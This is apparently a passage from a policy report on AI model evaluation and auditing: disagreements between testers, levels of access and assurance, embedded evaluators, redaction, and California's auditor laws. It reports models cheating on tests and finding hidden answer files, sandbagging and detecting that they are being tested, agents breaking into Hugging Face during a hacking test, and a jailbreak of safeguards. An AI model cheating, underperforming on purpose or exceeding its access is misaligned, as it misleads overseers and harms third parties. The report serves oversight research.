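All three rows come from one tester's data on one model, yet the highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. If a regulator had set a threshold of 40 hours, about a working week, the model would have been below it under METR's usual method and above it under either alternative. Its rank would also have changed. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that at 11.3 hours the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

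Each treatment has some justification. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the aim is to test whether the model can do the assigned task. But a model that finds a hidden answer file has shown some skill at gaining access it should not have, and in a cyber evaluation that skill could matter more than the original task. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, so it is less neutral than it sounds. The missing data is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

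METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. That was probably sensible, but another tester could easily have weighed the same evidence differently.

METR believes that the wording of the instructions and the harness prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so even careful testers may find different rates. The problem also seems to have grown quickly. OpenAI's playbook describes an earlier METR evaluation of GPT-5.4 in which removing credit for cheating cut the estimate from roughly 13 hours to about 6.

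### OpenAI's advice to testers

OpenAI published its playbook in May 2026, before either of those disputes over scores. It mainly recommends that testers decide what claim a test is meant to support and choose a harness that suits that claim.

To measure the most a model can do, a tester should use the strongest set-up that a capable user would reasonably have. To compare two models, the tester should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and use either a shared harness or a set of harnesses chosen in advance. To test safeguards, the tester should use the strongest credible attack that the relevant adversary could carry out. Low scores in a simple shared harness would therefore be fair evidence of which model is better, but poor evidence that either is safe.

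The playbook also lists ways a score can mislead. Besides cheating, a model may refuse tasks or have seen the answers in training, and some tasks may be broken, for instance because a needed file is missing. A model may also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for this by making it appear that high scores could lead the developer to remove abilities or block the model's release. The model still answered correctly, but Apollo found clear signs that the model suspected an alignment test in 52% of those samples and in none of the comparison samples. Two testers whose scenarios differed in realism could therefore get different behaviour from the same model.

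OpenAI asks testers to report the exact system, harness and budget, how they tried to draw out the ability, and how they checked for these hazards. When attempts can be repeated, it suggests reporting the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate. This helps readers judge danger, because an attack that rarely succeeds may still be cheap to repeat until it does. For example, if 5% of attempts succeed and each costs $20, the expected cost of a successful attack is $400.

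This is good advice, although OpenAI has an interest in it. The company asks outside testers of its models to run at least a baseline in Codex, its coding product. Following its advice on ARC-AGI-3 would raise its scores. On tests for dangerous abilities, the same advice works against its commercial interest, because a better harness makes the model look more dangerous. A regulator could reasonably insist that a developer recommend the same quality of harness for both kinds of test.

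Shared guidance from the developer can also lead every tester to make the same mistake. METR received an OpenAI guide to setting up Codex for outside assessors. If every tester followed such a guide and it omitted an important setting, their results would agree closely but all be too low, so their agreement would not be evidence of accuracy.

### When government institutes tested together

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes ran the same tests on the same model, Meta's openly available Llama-3.1 405B. Their technical staff met weekly and documented their choices. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the results, which are probably the closest governments have come to publishing a controlled comparison of testers.

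One test, GSM8K, used primary-school maths problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but it scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in the United States'. The teams shared their code and logs and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's answers and used different methods to extract the final number from them. After they corrected these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

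On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the institutes deliberately wrote their prompts differently. The British institute got a score of 73.3, the Singaporean 77.5 and the American 82.7. The American team had asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent more time improving its instructions. The gap was larger than the one caused by the coding problem, even though nobody had made a mistake.

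*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later exercise, held in 2025, that tested agents, meaning models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. In the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Singapore ran two models on tasks in nine languages, and people in the participating countries marked the transcripts. Two other models also judged the transcripts. Their verdicts differed from the human ones in about 23% and 28% of cases on average, and were usually more lenient. When an agent started on a malicious request and then paused to ask a question, human markers called it a failure, but the model judges sometimes passed it because the agent had not finished the task. The human markers also disagreed with each other about whether some transcripts showed any harm.

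Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models on two sets of hacking exercises. They agreed on baseline settings, with ten attempts at each task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then varied one setting at a time. The choice of exercises affected the results most. Changing the prompt or removing a single tool had no significant effect. Doubling the token budget produced almost no extra successes, unlike in the British test cited by OpenAI. This difference suggests that testers need to find the right budget for each model and set of tasks. Faults in the practice computers affected between 13% and 40% of the tasks that the models failed, so a tester who checked for them might have reported a higher success rate.

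Making the models' output more random reduced the success of only one model. The full report by Seah and colleagues identifies it as Model E, but UK AISI's summary of the same work, *International joint testing exercise*, identifies it as Model F. The full report is presumably right, since it includes the detailed results.

This exercise was larger than the pilot but less informative about differences between testers, because the institutes mostly divided the work instead of duplicating it. An exercise between the two, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), focused on safeguards in different languages. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines the roles of all ten members of the institutes' international network in the three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models, while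 Kenya contributed tasks and marked transcripts but had no documented part in running a model. Marking transcripts is useful, but it cannot show whether an institute would have produced the same transcripts itself.

The network has since turned to written guidance. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that by February 2026, members agreed that testers should explain their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work, but not on how flexible a report template should be. They completed their first best-practice document around the time of a meeting in Seoul that summer. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the document covers comparability in both how testers run a model and how they score it. This guidance should prevent some accidental differences, but testers would need another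 joint test to find out how many.

### How to measure the disagreement

Laboratories that test blood or drinking water have long had the same problem, and they divide it into two parts. If one laboratory measures the same sample repeatedly, its results will vary a little. If several laboratories measure it, their results will usually vary more, because each has its own equipment and habits. Statisticians measure the spread with variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and under the usual assumptions the two parts add up:

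reproducibility variance = between-tester variance + within-tester variance

The three SQuAD2.0 scores have a variance of about 22. Britain and the United States reported margins of 0.4 and 0.3 points. Even if those margins are single standard errors, they imply a within-tester variance of only about 0.1, so more than 99% of the variation came from differences between the institutes. Three results give only a rough estimate, and the teams had varied their prompts on purpose. But a customer who saw only the American score and its margin could easily have thought the score was far more certain than it was.

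Within-tester variation is sometimes larger. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reports that an AI judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of items when it rescored them, even with its randomness setting at zero. It proposes that testers report a difference only if it is larger than the spread of their own repeated runs plus a set margin. *Vibe Code Bench* (2026) found fairly stable scoring in a test of building web applications. For two of the three models it examined, about 92% of the variance came from the model writing a different application each time. In such cases, a tester would learn more by running the model again than by rescoring the same output.

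A tester can reduce this kind of variation on its own, at some expense. It cannot discover between-tester variation without comparing its results with someone else's, which is the purpose of proficiency testing. An organiser sends every laboratory a portion of the same material, collects the results and gives each one a score:

z = (tester's result − assigned value) ÷ accepted standard deviation

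The assigned value is the organiser's best estimate of the right answer. The accepted standard deviation is the typical spread the organiser will tolerate among competent laboratories. A z between −2 and 2 is normally satisfactory. In either direction, a value between 2 and 3 is a warning, and 3 or more calls for an investigation. These limits come from the normal distribution, or bell curve. If a laboratory has no systematic error and the accepted spread is right, its score will fall beyond ±2 by chance about once in 20 rounds, and beyond ±3 about once in 370.

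This example shows how the 2024 pilot might have looked as a proficiency test. The scores are real, but the assigned values (96 for GSM8K and 78 for SQuAD2.0) and the accepted standard deviations (1 and 2, respectively) are invented.

| Institute | GSM8K, first result | z | SQuAD2.0 | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | −6.10 | 77.5 | −0.25 |
| Britain | 94.8 | −1.20 | 73.3 | −2.35 |
| United States | 96.4 | +0.40 | 82.7 | +2.35 |

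The method works well on GSM8K, where Singapore's first result would have triggered an investigation and there was a real technical problem. It works less well on SQuAD2.0, where Britain and the United States both get a warning, although the American team scored high by drawing more ability out of the model, which is arguably what a tester should do.

A laboratory can overestimate or underestimate the lead in a water sample, whereas a tester looking for a dangerous ability in an AI model is more likely to miss one than to report one that the model lacks, provided the tester has ruled out cheating and leaked answers. If the organiser used the average of all testers' results as the assigned value, against which each tester is scored, it would penalise the most skilful testers. The best verified result would often be a better choice.

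### What every tester could measure

An openly available model is the obvious one for testers to share, because they can all download the same file. The pilot showed that this works. But such a model may be less capable than frontier models, and a team that is good at testing it may not know how to get the best performance from a newer one. Testers could also look up earlier results for the shared model.

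A developer could instead preserve one version of a closed model and let several approved testers use it. This would be closer to the testers' real work, but it would depend on the developer's cooperation and, when testers are in other countries, on governments too. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. In October, Britain's AI minister said that the country's institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He also acknowledged that a country using someone else's technology cannot take its access for granted.

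Scoring is easier to check separately. An organiser could send every tester the same 200 recorded transcripts, including some with subtle cheating, and compare their verdicts. Nobody would need access to a dangerous model, and the exercise would cost little.

The most interesting possibility is to give testers a model with a planted ability. An organiser could train an open model to fail certain hacking tasks unless the prompt contained a secret phrase, then use the phrase to measure how well the model could really do. That measurement would be the assigned value, so it would not depend on the testers' average. Each tester would then try to reveal the ability without the phrase. Finding a planted ability is not quite the same as finding a natural one, but a team that repeatedly missed planted abilities should not be trusted to declare a frontier model harmless.

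### Opposite verdicts from 40 tasks

The invented testers, A and B, each draw 40 tasks at random from the same large pool, and each task ends in success or failure. The model succeeds on 12 tasks (30%) in A's test and 22 (55%) in B's. The danger line is 50%, so A reports that the model is below it and B reports that the model is above it.

The gap is 25 percentage points. Its standard error, a measure of how much it would typically vary through the luck of the draw, is:

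√(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 40 + 0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.107, or 10.7 points

The gap is therefore about 2.3 standard errors. If the two testers had been measuring the same thing in the same way, a gap this large would appear only about 2% of the time. The regulator should suspect a difference in method, such as better memory in B's harness, but it has not proved one.

It should also look at each result separately. The approximate 95% confidence interval is 16% to 44% for A and 40% to 70% for B. A's interval lies wholly below the 50% danger line, but B's includes values on both sides. If the regulator restricts a model unless the whole interval is below 50%, it would restrict this model on B's result but not on A's. If it restricts a model only when the whole interval is above 50%, it would not restrict this one on either result. The decision rule matters as much as the choice of tester, so the regulator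 should set it before anyone sees the results.

Averaging the results would be a poor way to settle the matter. The combined success rate of 42.5% (34 in 80) looks safely below the threshold but may describe neither set-up. Running more tasks would not necessarily help either. With 400 tasks each and the same success rates, the standard error would fall to about 3.4 points, but this would only make the regulator more certain that the testers disagreed.

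A better approach is for both testers to run the same 40 tasks, then swap harnesses. If A gets about 22 successes with B's harness, the harness is the main cause of their different results. The regulator can then ask which harness is closer to what an attacker would have. When the question is about danger, that will usually be the stronger harness, so B's verdict should probably stand.

### A common core and separate probes

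One serious objection to making testers more alike is that developers can train for a fixed test, sometimes by accident when its questions end up in their training data. A legal threshold based on one set of exercises has the same weakness. OpenAI therefore recommends private or newly written tasks where possible, but nobody can compare the results if every tester writes its own.

A fixed test can also miss a risk that its designers did not expect. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts found an attack that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. They then built a custom harness to keep the attack working over long conversations. A standard list of attacks written beforehand would probably not have included this one. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier model developers, lists independence of method among the benefits of outside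 assessment, and requiring all testers to use identical methods would remove that benefit.

The usual reply is that every tester would run a small common core of tasks with fixed settings, then spend the rest of its time on its own probes. The core would come from a large private pool, with some tasks retired each year and others kept to link new results to old ones. METR already does something similar. When it expanded its tasks and changed its testing software, it re-evaluated models under the new set-up so that the scores it compared came from the same tasks and software.

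This seems the best arrangement available, but only if the core stays small. SecureBio had four working days with Astra, and a core that took three of them would leave only one to look for anything new. A private pool also needs a trustworthy keeper, because one leak could make it useless to every tester.

Regulators would have to treat the two kinds of result differently. If a tester's own probe reveals a dangerous ability and someone else can repeat the finding, it should count against the model even if the model passed the core. A developer should not be able to dismiss the finding because other models did not face the same probe. A probe that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, since the tester may have been unlucky or not very good. Planted abilities could help here by giving regulators a record of how often each team finds an ability that is present.

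## How much the certifier saw, and what its report must say

The problems a tester can find depend on its access. Suppose several testers report that they found no evidence that a model can carry out a serious cyberattack. A tester with an ordinary customer account cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or the safeguards blocked the tests. A tester who can switch the safeguards off can tell, but only for the version the developer supplied. A tester who can also read internal records and interview staff might discover that the developer's own team got much further with the same model. Someone who works inside the company all year would probably notice when a newer version made the finding out of date.

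The same finding therefore deserves different amounts of trust. Let p be a reader's initial estimate of the chance that the model has the dangerous ability, and d the chance that the tester would have found it if it were there. If the tester never raises false alarms, then after a clean report:

chance that the ability is there = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

If p is 20%, a clean report lowers the estimate only to about 15% when the tester would catch the ability 30% of the time (d), and to about 2% when the tester would catch it 90% of the time. Nobody knows d for any real evaluator of frontier models, although tests with planted abilities could give a rough idea.

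When the certifier gets access also matters. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). By then the developer's staff may have used the model for months, and some risks depend on how well the company monitors that use. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions since GPT-4, but testing earlier doesn't show how well the company monitors internal use. Apollo's argument is sound, though Apollo has an interest in it because it wants to work as an embedded evaluator.

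### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit can support. The table condenses the paper's description of them.

| Level | Scope and duration | Access | What it can detect | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | One AI system and the decisions about it; a few weeks to a few months | Several versions through an interface, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; basic failures in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; practice that differs from the documents; hidden systems; any deliberate concealment |
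| 2, moderate | One or more systems and the company's wider practices; at least several months | Some of the models' internals; samples of training and test logs; computing records; past incidents; staff from several departments | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment; undisclosed training |
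| 3, high | The whole company; several years | All models and training data; any process, decision or relevant employee; continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting; undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself; compromised hardware suppliers |
| 4, very high | The whole company, including its hardware; continuous | Tamper-evident records; several independent teams; unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

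For example, suppose a developer claims to monitor everything its AI agents do inside the company, but engineers in one data centre switched the monitor off to save computing power and forgot to turn it back on. A level 1 auditor reads the policy, interviews the head of monitoring and finds nothing wrong. A level 2 auditor asks for a sample of logs. If the gap affects 5% of the logs and the auditor draws 20 at random, the chance of missing it is still about 36% (0.95²⁰). A sample of 60 would cut that to about 5%, but neither figure holds if the developer picks the sample. At level 3, the auditor's own monitoring should reveal the gap soon after it opens. Level 4 would matter if somebody had forged the logs to hide the gap.

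An auditor can also be right about everything it examined and still give readers the wrong impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. The public product might have excellent safeguards while staff use a more capable internal model with few of them. Or the company might protect its customer interface carefully but store the model on poorly secured machines, so a thief could run it without any safeguards. This is why the higher levels cover whole companies.

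The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It gives very uncertain cost estimates of $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels, neither of which looked feasible before 2027. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, so they have some interest in increasing demand for them. Even so, the scale makes it much harder to present three weeks of access to an interface as an examination of a company.

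Its weakness is that each level combines scope, access and duration, and a real assessment may score high on one and low on another.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let outsiders examine the incident, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the examination in unusual detail.

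Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, then contracting with METR, worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in late July and August. They agreed with OpenAI to examine seven questions, covering which models took part, their instructions, what they did and why, whether they concealed it or worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes.

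Within that scope, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and conversations in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. But they could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted, and they had to ask OpenAI for data instead of searching its systems themselves.

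The investigators' access also improved over time. OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit, and for the first two visits it supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out how incomplete their data was, OpenAI invited them back and provided a much broader set. They learned only on the third visit that a label they had taken for a phase of a project was the name of an agent. If they had had only the two planned days, they might well have published that mistake.

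The investigators also estimated how much they were missing, using a method other certifiers could copy. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript behind each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their data produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main message board, although small parts of most transcripts were missing.

METR took no payment, but OpenAI provided free use of its models to analyse the evidence. METR put the value at about $400,000, within the range Brundage and colleagues give for an entire level 1 audit. California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* points out that the model used for this analysis came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. METR lists its heavy reliance on AI analysts as a limitation. The AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages and made errors that the investigators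 did not catch for some time.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a high-level account of the scope and terms. It allowed only 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. METR states at the front of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. METR also disclosed that its worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It stands by its substantive claims, and readers can reasonably accept them, but readers should not infer much from the report's warm tone towards OpenAI.

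This investigation is hard to place on the four-level scale. Its access to records and staff was in some respects at least as good as level 2, but it lasted only days and covered one incident. It provides good evidence of what the agents did, but almost none about whether OpenAI's safeguards are adequate now. A reader commenting on an online copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates plane crashes. That would require a law, since the board can investigate without an airline's invitation.

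### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's. On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same, and the White House Accord came later that month. The two companies have since carried out their pledges to different degrees.

Anthropic went further. By 15 October it had given six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the withheld material. Anthropic also encourages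 its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

This improves on METR's earlier arrangements. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies provided their most capable internal models and a good deal of private information, but they approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

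So far METR is the only evaluator with this access. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and SecureBio is in the lowest. Evaluators in that tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Middle-tier evaluators will receive more information and can publish without permission. Despite the September announcement, Accenture's work was still at an early stage in October, and its access was more limited than METR's.

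OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the main terms. Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against the company and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

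Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may remove confidential information from them, but may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

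Mowshowitz welcomes these agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise, which seems right. OpenAI gives each evaluator the resources that OpenAI judges necessary for a particular project, whereas an employee can keep investigating a problem that leads outside the original project. OpenAI describes the work as a first phase, so it may widen access later. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such arrangements may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a developer's decisions.

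### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators who depend on interviews need a developer's staff to feel free to talk. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), a report by NPR.

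Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him verbally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, and gave no details. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang warned that remaining staff would conclude that working closely with outsiders could get them fired.

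OpenAI gives a different account. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which a spokesperson said an internal investigation had confirmed that all three mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. The company also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm, and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns. It has said it agrees with the researchers' recommendations on outside evaluation.

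Parts of both accounts could be true. In their letter, the researchers say Balesni removed sensitive details from material before he shared it, according to an Associated Press report cited in The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*. He could have done so carefully and still broken a rule requiring approval. Without seeing the material and the rule, outsiders cannot tell whether he broke the rule, or whether OpenAI would have enforced it against someone less critical of the company.

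Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. The November agreement suggests it has not. But an evaluator cannot easily tell when an employee has withheld a warning. Access agreements could reduce the problem by listing the subjects staff may discuss, forbidding retaliation for discussing them, and naming someone to settle doubtful cases quickly. Private staff interviews, which METR asked developers in October to allow, would also help.

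### California's recommendations

California has considered making embedding compulsory. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the state's Government Operations Agency to consult experts on several possible changes to the law. One would require frontier companies to host a designated verification organisation onsite for regular audits and evaluations, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). The agency had until 16 November to report on whether this was feasible and would work.

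The recommendations Newsom released on 18 November would require companies to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state would license the verifiers and could revoke their licences. Neither account mentions a duty to host verifiers onsite. Verification during training would still be difficult without something close to embedding them in the company, because an evaluator who arrives only shortly before release has missed most of what it is supposed to verify. The recommendations have no legal force, and legislators could not propose bills based on them until 7 December.

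### What a comparable report contains

California has at least settled some of what an auditor must write down. AB 1405, the law that also creates the state's register of auditors, specifies the contents of reports on audits for compliance with state law. The legal site Mondaq lists them:

- the audit's scope and objectives
- the results and supporting documentation
- measures to fix any deficiencies
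- whether the company followed its internal safety standards
- the audit's limitations
- a signed and dated compliance statement

These are sensible requirements, but an auditor could meet them and still leave out much of what a reader needs for a comparison. Brundage and colleagues would add the assurance level, the auditor's reasoning and any reservations. In these two invented reports, both auditors conclude that a developer's monitoring works as described:

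| Entry | Auditor A | Auditor B |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | "The current model" | The version released on 3 March, tested with and without filters |
| Access | Interface and policy documents for three weeks | Logs, computing records and 25 staff interviews over five months |
| Access refused | Blank | Logs for one internal model; the developer cited a customer contract |
| Dissent | Blank | One of six assessors thought the alarm threshold was too high; reasons attached |
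| Redactions | Blank | Four passages, none of which would change the conclusion |
| Expiry | Blank | 30 June, or earlier if the developer replaces the model |

A hurried reader might prefer Auditor A's report because it contains no bad news. A common form should require every auditor to write "none" where that is the answer, so that readers don't mistake an omission for a clean result.

The entry on refused access should include what the auditor asked for, the developer's reason for refusing, and which conclusions the refusal weakens. If the developer has no good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should assume the worst about the missing evidence, as financial auditors sometimes do. The report should also include unresolved disagreements within the team. The developer should be able to correct factual errors and publish a reply, but not soften an assessor's objection into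 wording that everyone accepts.

### When a finding expires

Audits of AI systems go out of date quickly. The joint offering from the American accountants' institute and AIUC deals with this by retesting AI agents every quarter. That is a good start, although a developer that updates its model every six weeks could be two versions ahead by the next test. A fixed expiry date is easy to understand and enforce, but an audit should be able to expire before then.

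Brundage and colleagues would also downgrade a certificate automatically after a material change, though they admit there is no agreement on what counts as material. A workable first list might include a new model, access to new tools, weaker filters, a much larger group of users, and a serious incident. If the list included trivial updates, auditors would spend most of their time renewing certificates, and customers would learn to ignore expired ones.

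Findings in the same report can stay valid for different lengths of time. A finding about who may approve a release might stay valid for a year. A test result on whether a model can write working attack code should expire when the developer replaces the model, and a finding about live filters needs continuous monitoring to remain useful. An auditor that set one expiry date for all three would either discard findings that are still valid or keep some that are out of date.

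### What can stay secret

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some evidence private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some information would help malicious actors and that some details of training and computing are commercially sensitive. In biology, even the test questions and answers can be dangerous. An auditor who works for several developers might also carry one company's secrets to another.

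But a developer that controls publication can give a false picture even if every published word is true. Suppose ten evaluators review a company and three find serious problems. If the company blocks those three reports, the public sees only the seven favourable ones. Anthropic's lowest tier would allow this. According to CNA, Reuters reported earlier in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. If every assessment were entered in a public register before work began, the public could at least tell when a report was missing.

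The best compromise is probably to publish conclusions by default and withhold only evidence that would do harm if published. Brundage and colleagues suggest that boards, senior executives and in some cases regulators should receive the full report, while the public gets a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. An arbitrator could settle disputes over redactions. If an auditor finds a weakness that criminals could exploit, it could publish the severity first and the details after the developer has fixed the weakness.

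Some of the certifier's conclusions will reveal a little about the developer's secrets, and the developer will sometimes have a fair complaint. But developers already decide what to build and when to release it. If they also decide whether anyone hears about an unfavourable finding, an outside certifier adds very little to a system card.

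## Who may act as a certifier

Anyone in California can currently sell AI audits, even without relevant experience. From 1 January 2029, people will have to register with the state before they offer, sell or conduct certain AI audits. A companion law creates a voluntary scheme in which the state can designate auditors with demonstrated expertise as IVOs. Mondaq describes California as the first state to regulate who may audit AI.

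Schemes for admitting certifiers tend to follow the same steps. An applicant submits evidence about itself, an official body checks the evidence against published criteria and decides, and the public can look up the result. Once admitted, the certifier reports changes, renews its status periodically, and can lose it for misconduct. California's two laws divide these steps rather unevenly.

### The register

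Suppose a laboratory of twelve biologists that tests AI models also wants to start auditing developers' safeguards. Under the final text of the registration law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the laboratory would apply to California's Government Operations Agency, which oversees much of the state's administration. It would submit its name and contact details, the California laws under which it audits, any accreditations it holds, a description of up to 500 words, and a standard operating procedure. The procedure must name the standards the laboratory applies and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The agency would then issue a registration number and publish the information with a notice that California does not endorse the auditor.

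To register, the biologists do not have to show that they can carry out an audit. The law lists no grounds for refusing an applicant who supplies the required information and pays the annual fee, although the agency may adopt further professional standards.

The rules get stricter once the laboratory starts work. It must not audit a developer if a financial or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, and it must not audit controls that it helped to design. Anyone who worked for the developer on the matter under audit in the past 12 months cannot join the audit team. The team as a whole must have the skills the audit needs. The laboratory must keep its records for ten years and tell the agency within 90 days if its published details become materially wrong.

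Members of the public can report misconduct through the agency's website, and an auditor may not stop its own staff from doing so or punish them for it. The agency may then investigate and remove the auditor from the register, after giving it written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. But the law does not require routine inspections, so enforcement depends largely on complaints, and the people best placed to make them are often employees of the auditor or the developer.

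The law treats licensed accountants differently. If they comply with their profession's standards, it counts them as meeting its rules on independence and the contents of reports. When the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. This avoids regulating accountants twice, but an accountant and another auditor who made the same mistake could face different investigators with different habits.

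The law covers only audits of internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs in order to comply with state law. California already requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so an auditor who checks whether they do would need to register. A tester who measures whether a model can help design a pathogen probably would not, because that test doesn't examine a control. The register could therefore list many accountants but few of the people who test frontier models.

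Legislators also loosened the bill's requirements before passing it. The 2025 version, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), required an operating procedure detailed enough for a third party to judge whether the auditor followed best practice. The final law requires only references to standards and the basis for claims about accuracy, so a reader of the register may learn which standards an auditor uses but not how it applies them. The 2025 version also barred an auditor from taking a job with a developer for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while taking part in the audit, so they could do so once it ends.

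### The dates

The statute gives the agency until 1 January 2029 to set up the register. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Newsom signed on 18 September, brings that deadline forward to 1 December 2027. The agency must also set up the register's fees and complaints system by then, and then start issuing registration numbers. The order also brings forward the deadline for publishing the application requirements, procedures and criteria for IVOs, from 1 January 2028 to 1 May 2027. Mondaq's summary mistakenly gives this May date as the register's deadline in one place, though it gives the correct date in another.

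The order does not mention the ban on unregistered auditing, which still begins on 1 January 2029. For about 13 months before then, auditors will be able to register but will not have to. During that period, a developer that wants to look careful could insist on a registered auditor, and the agency could find out how many auditors there are.

### Designation as an IVO

The second law, SB 813, has a real selection stage. An applicant must submit its qualifications, the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it proposes to use, and documents that let the agency verify its claims. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider, at a minimum, whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system and identify the metrics behind its assessment, whether it has enough technical expertise, how it handles conflicts of interest, and whether it is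 independent of the companies it assesses. It may take market-rate fees from those companies, provided that payment does not depend on the result.

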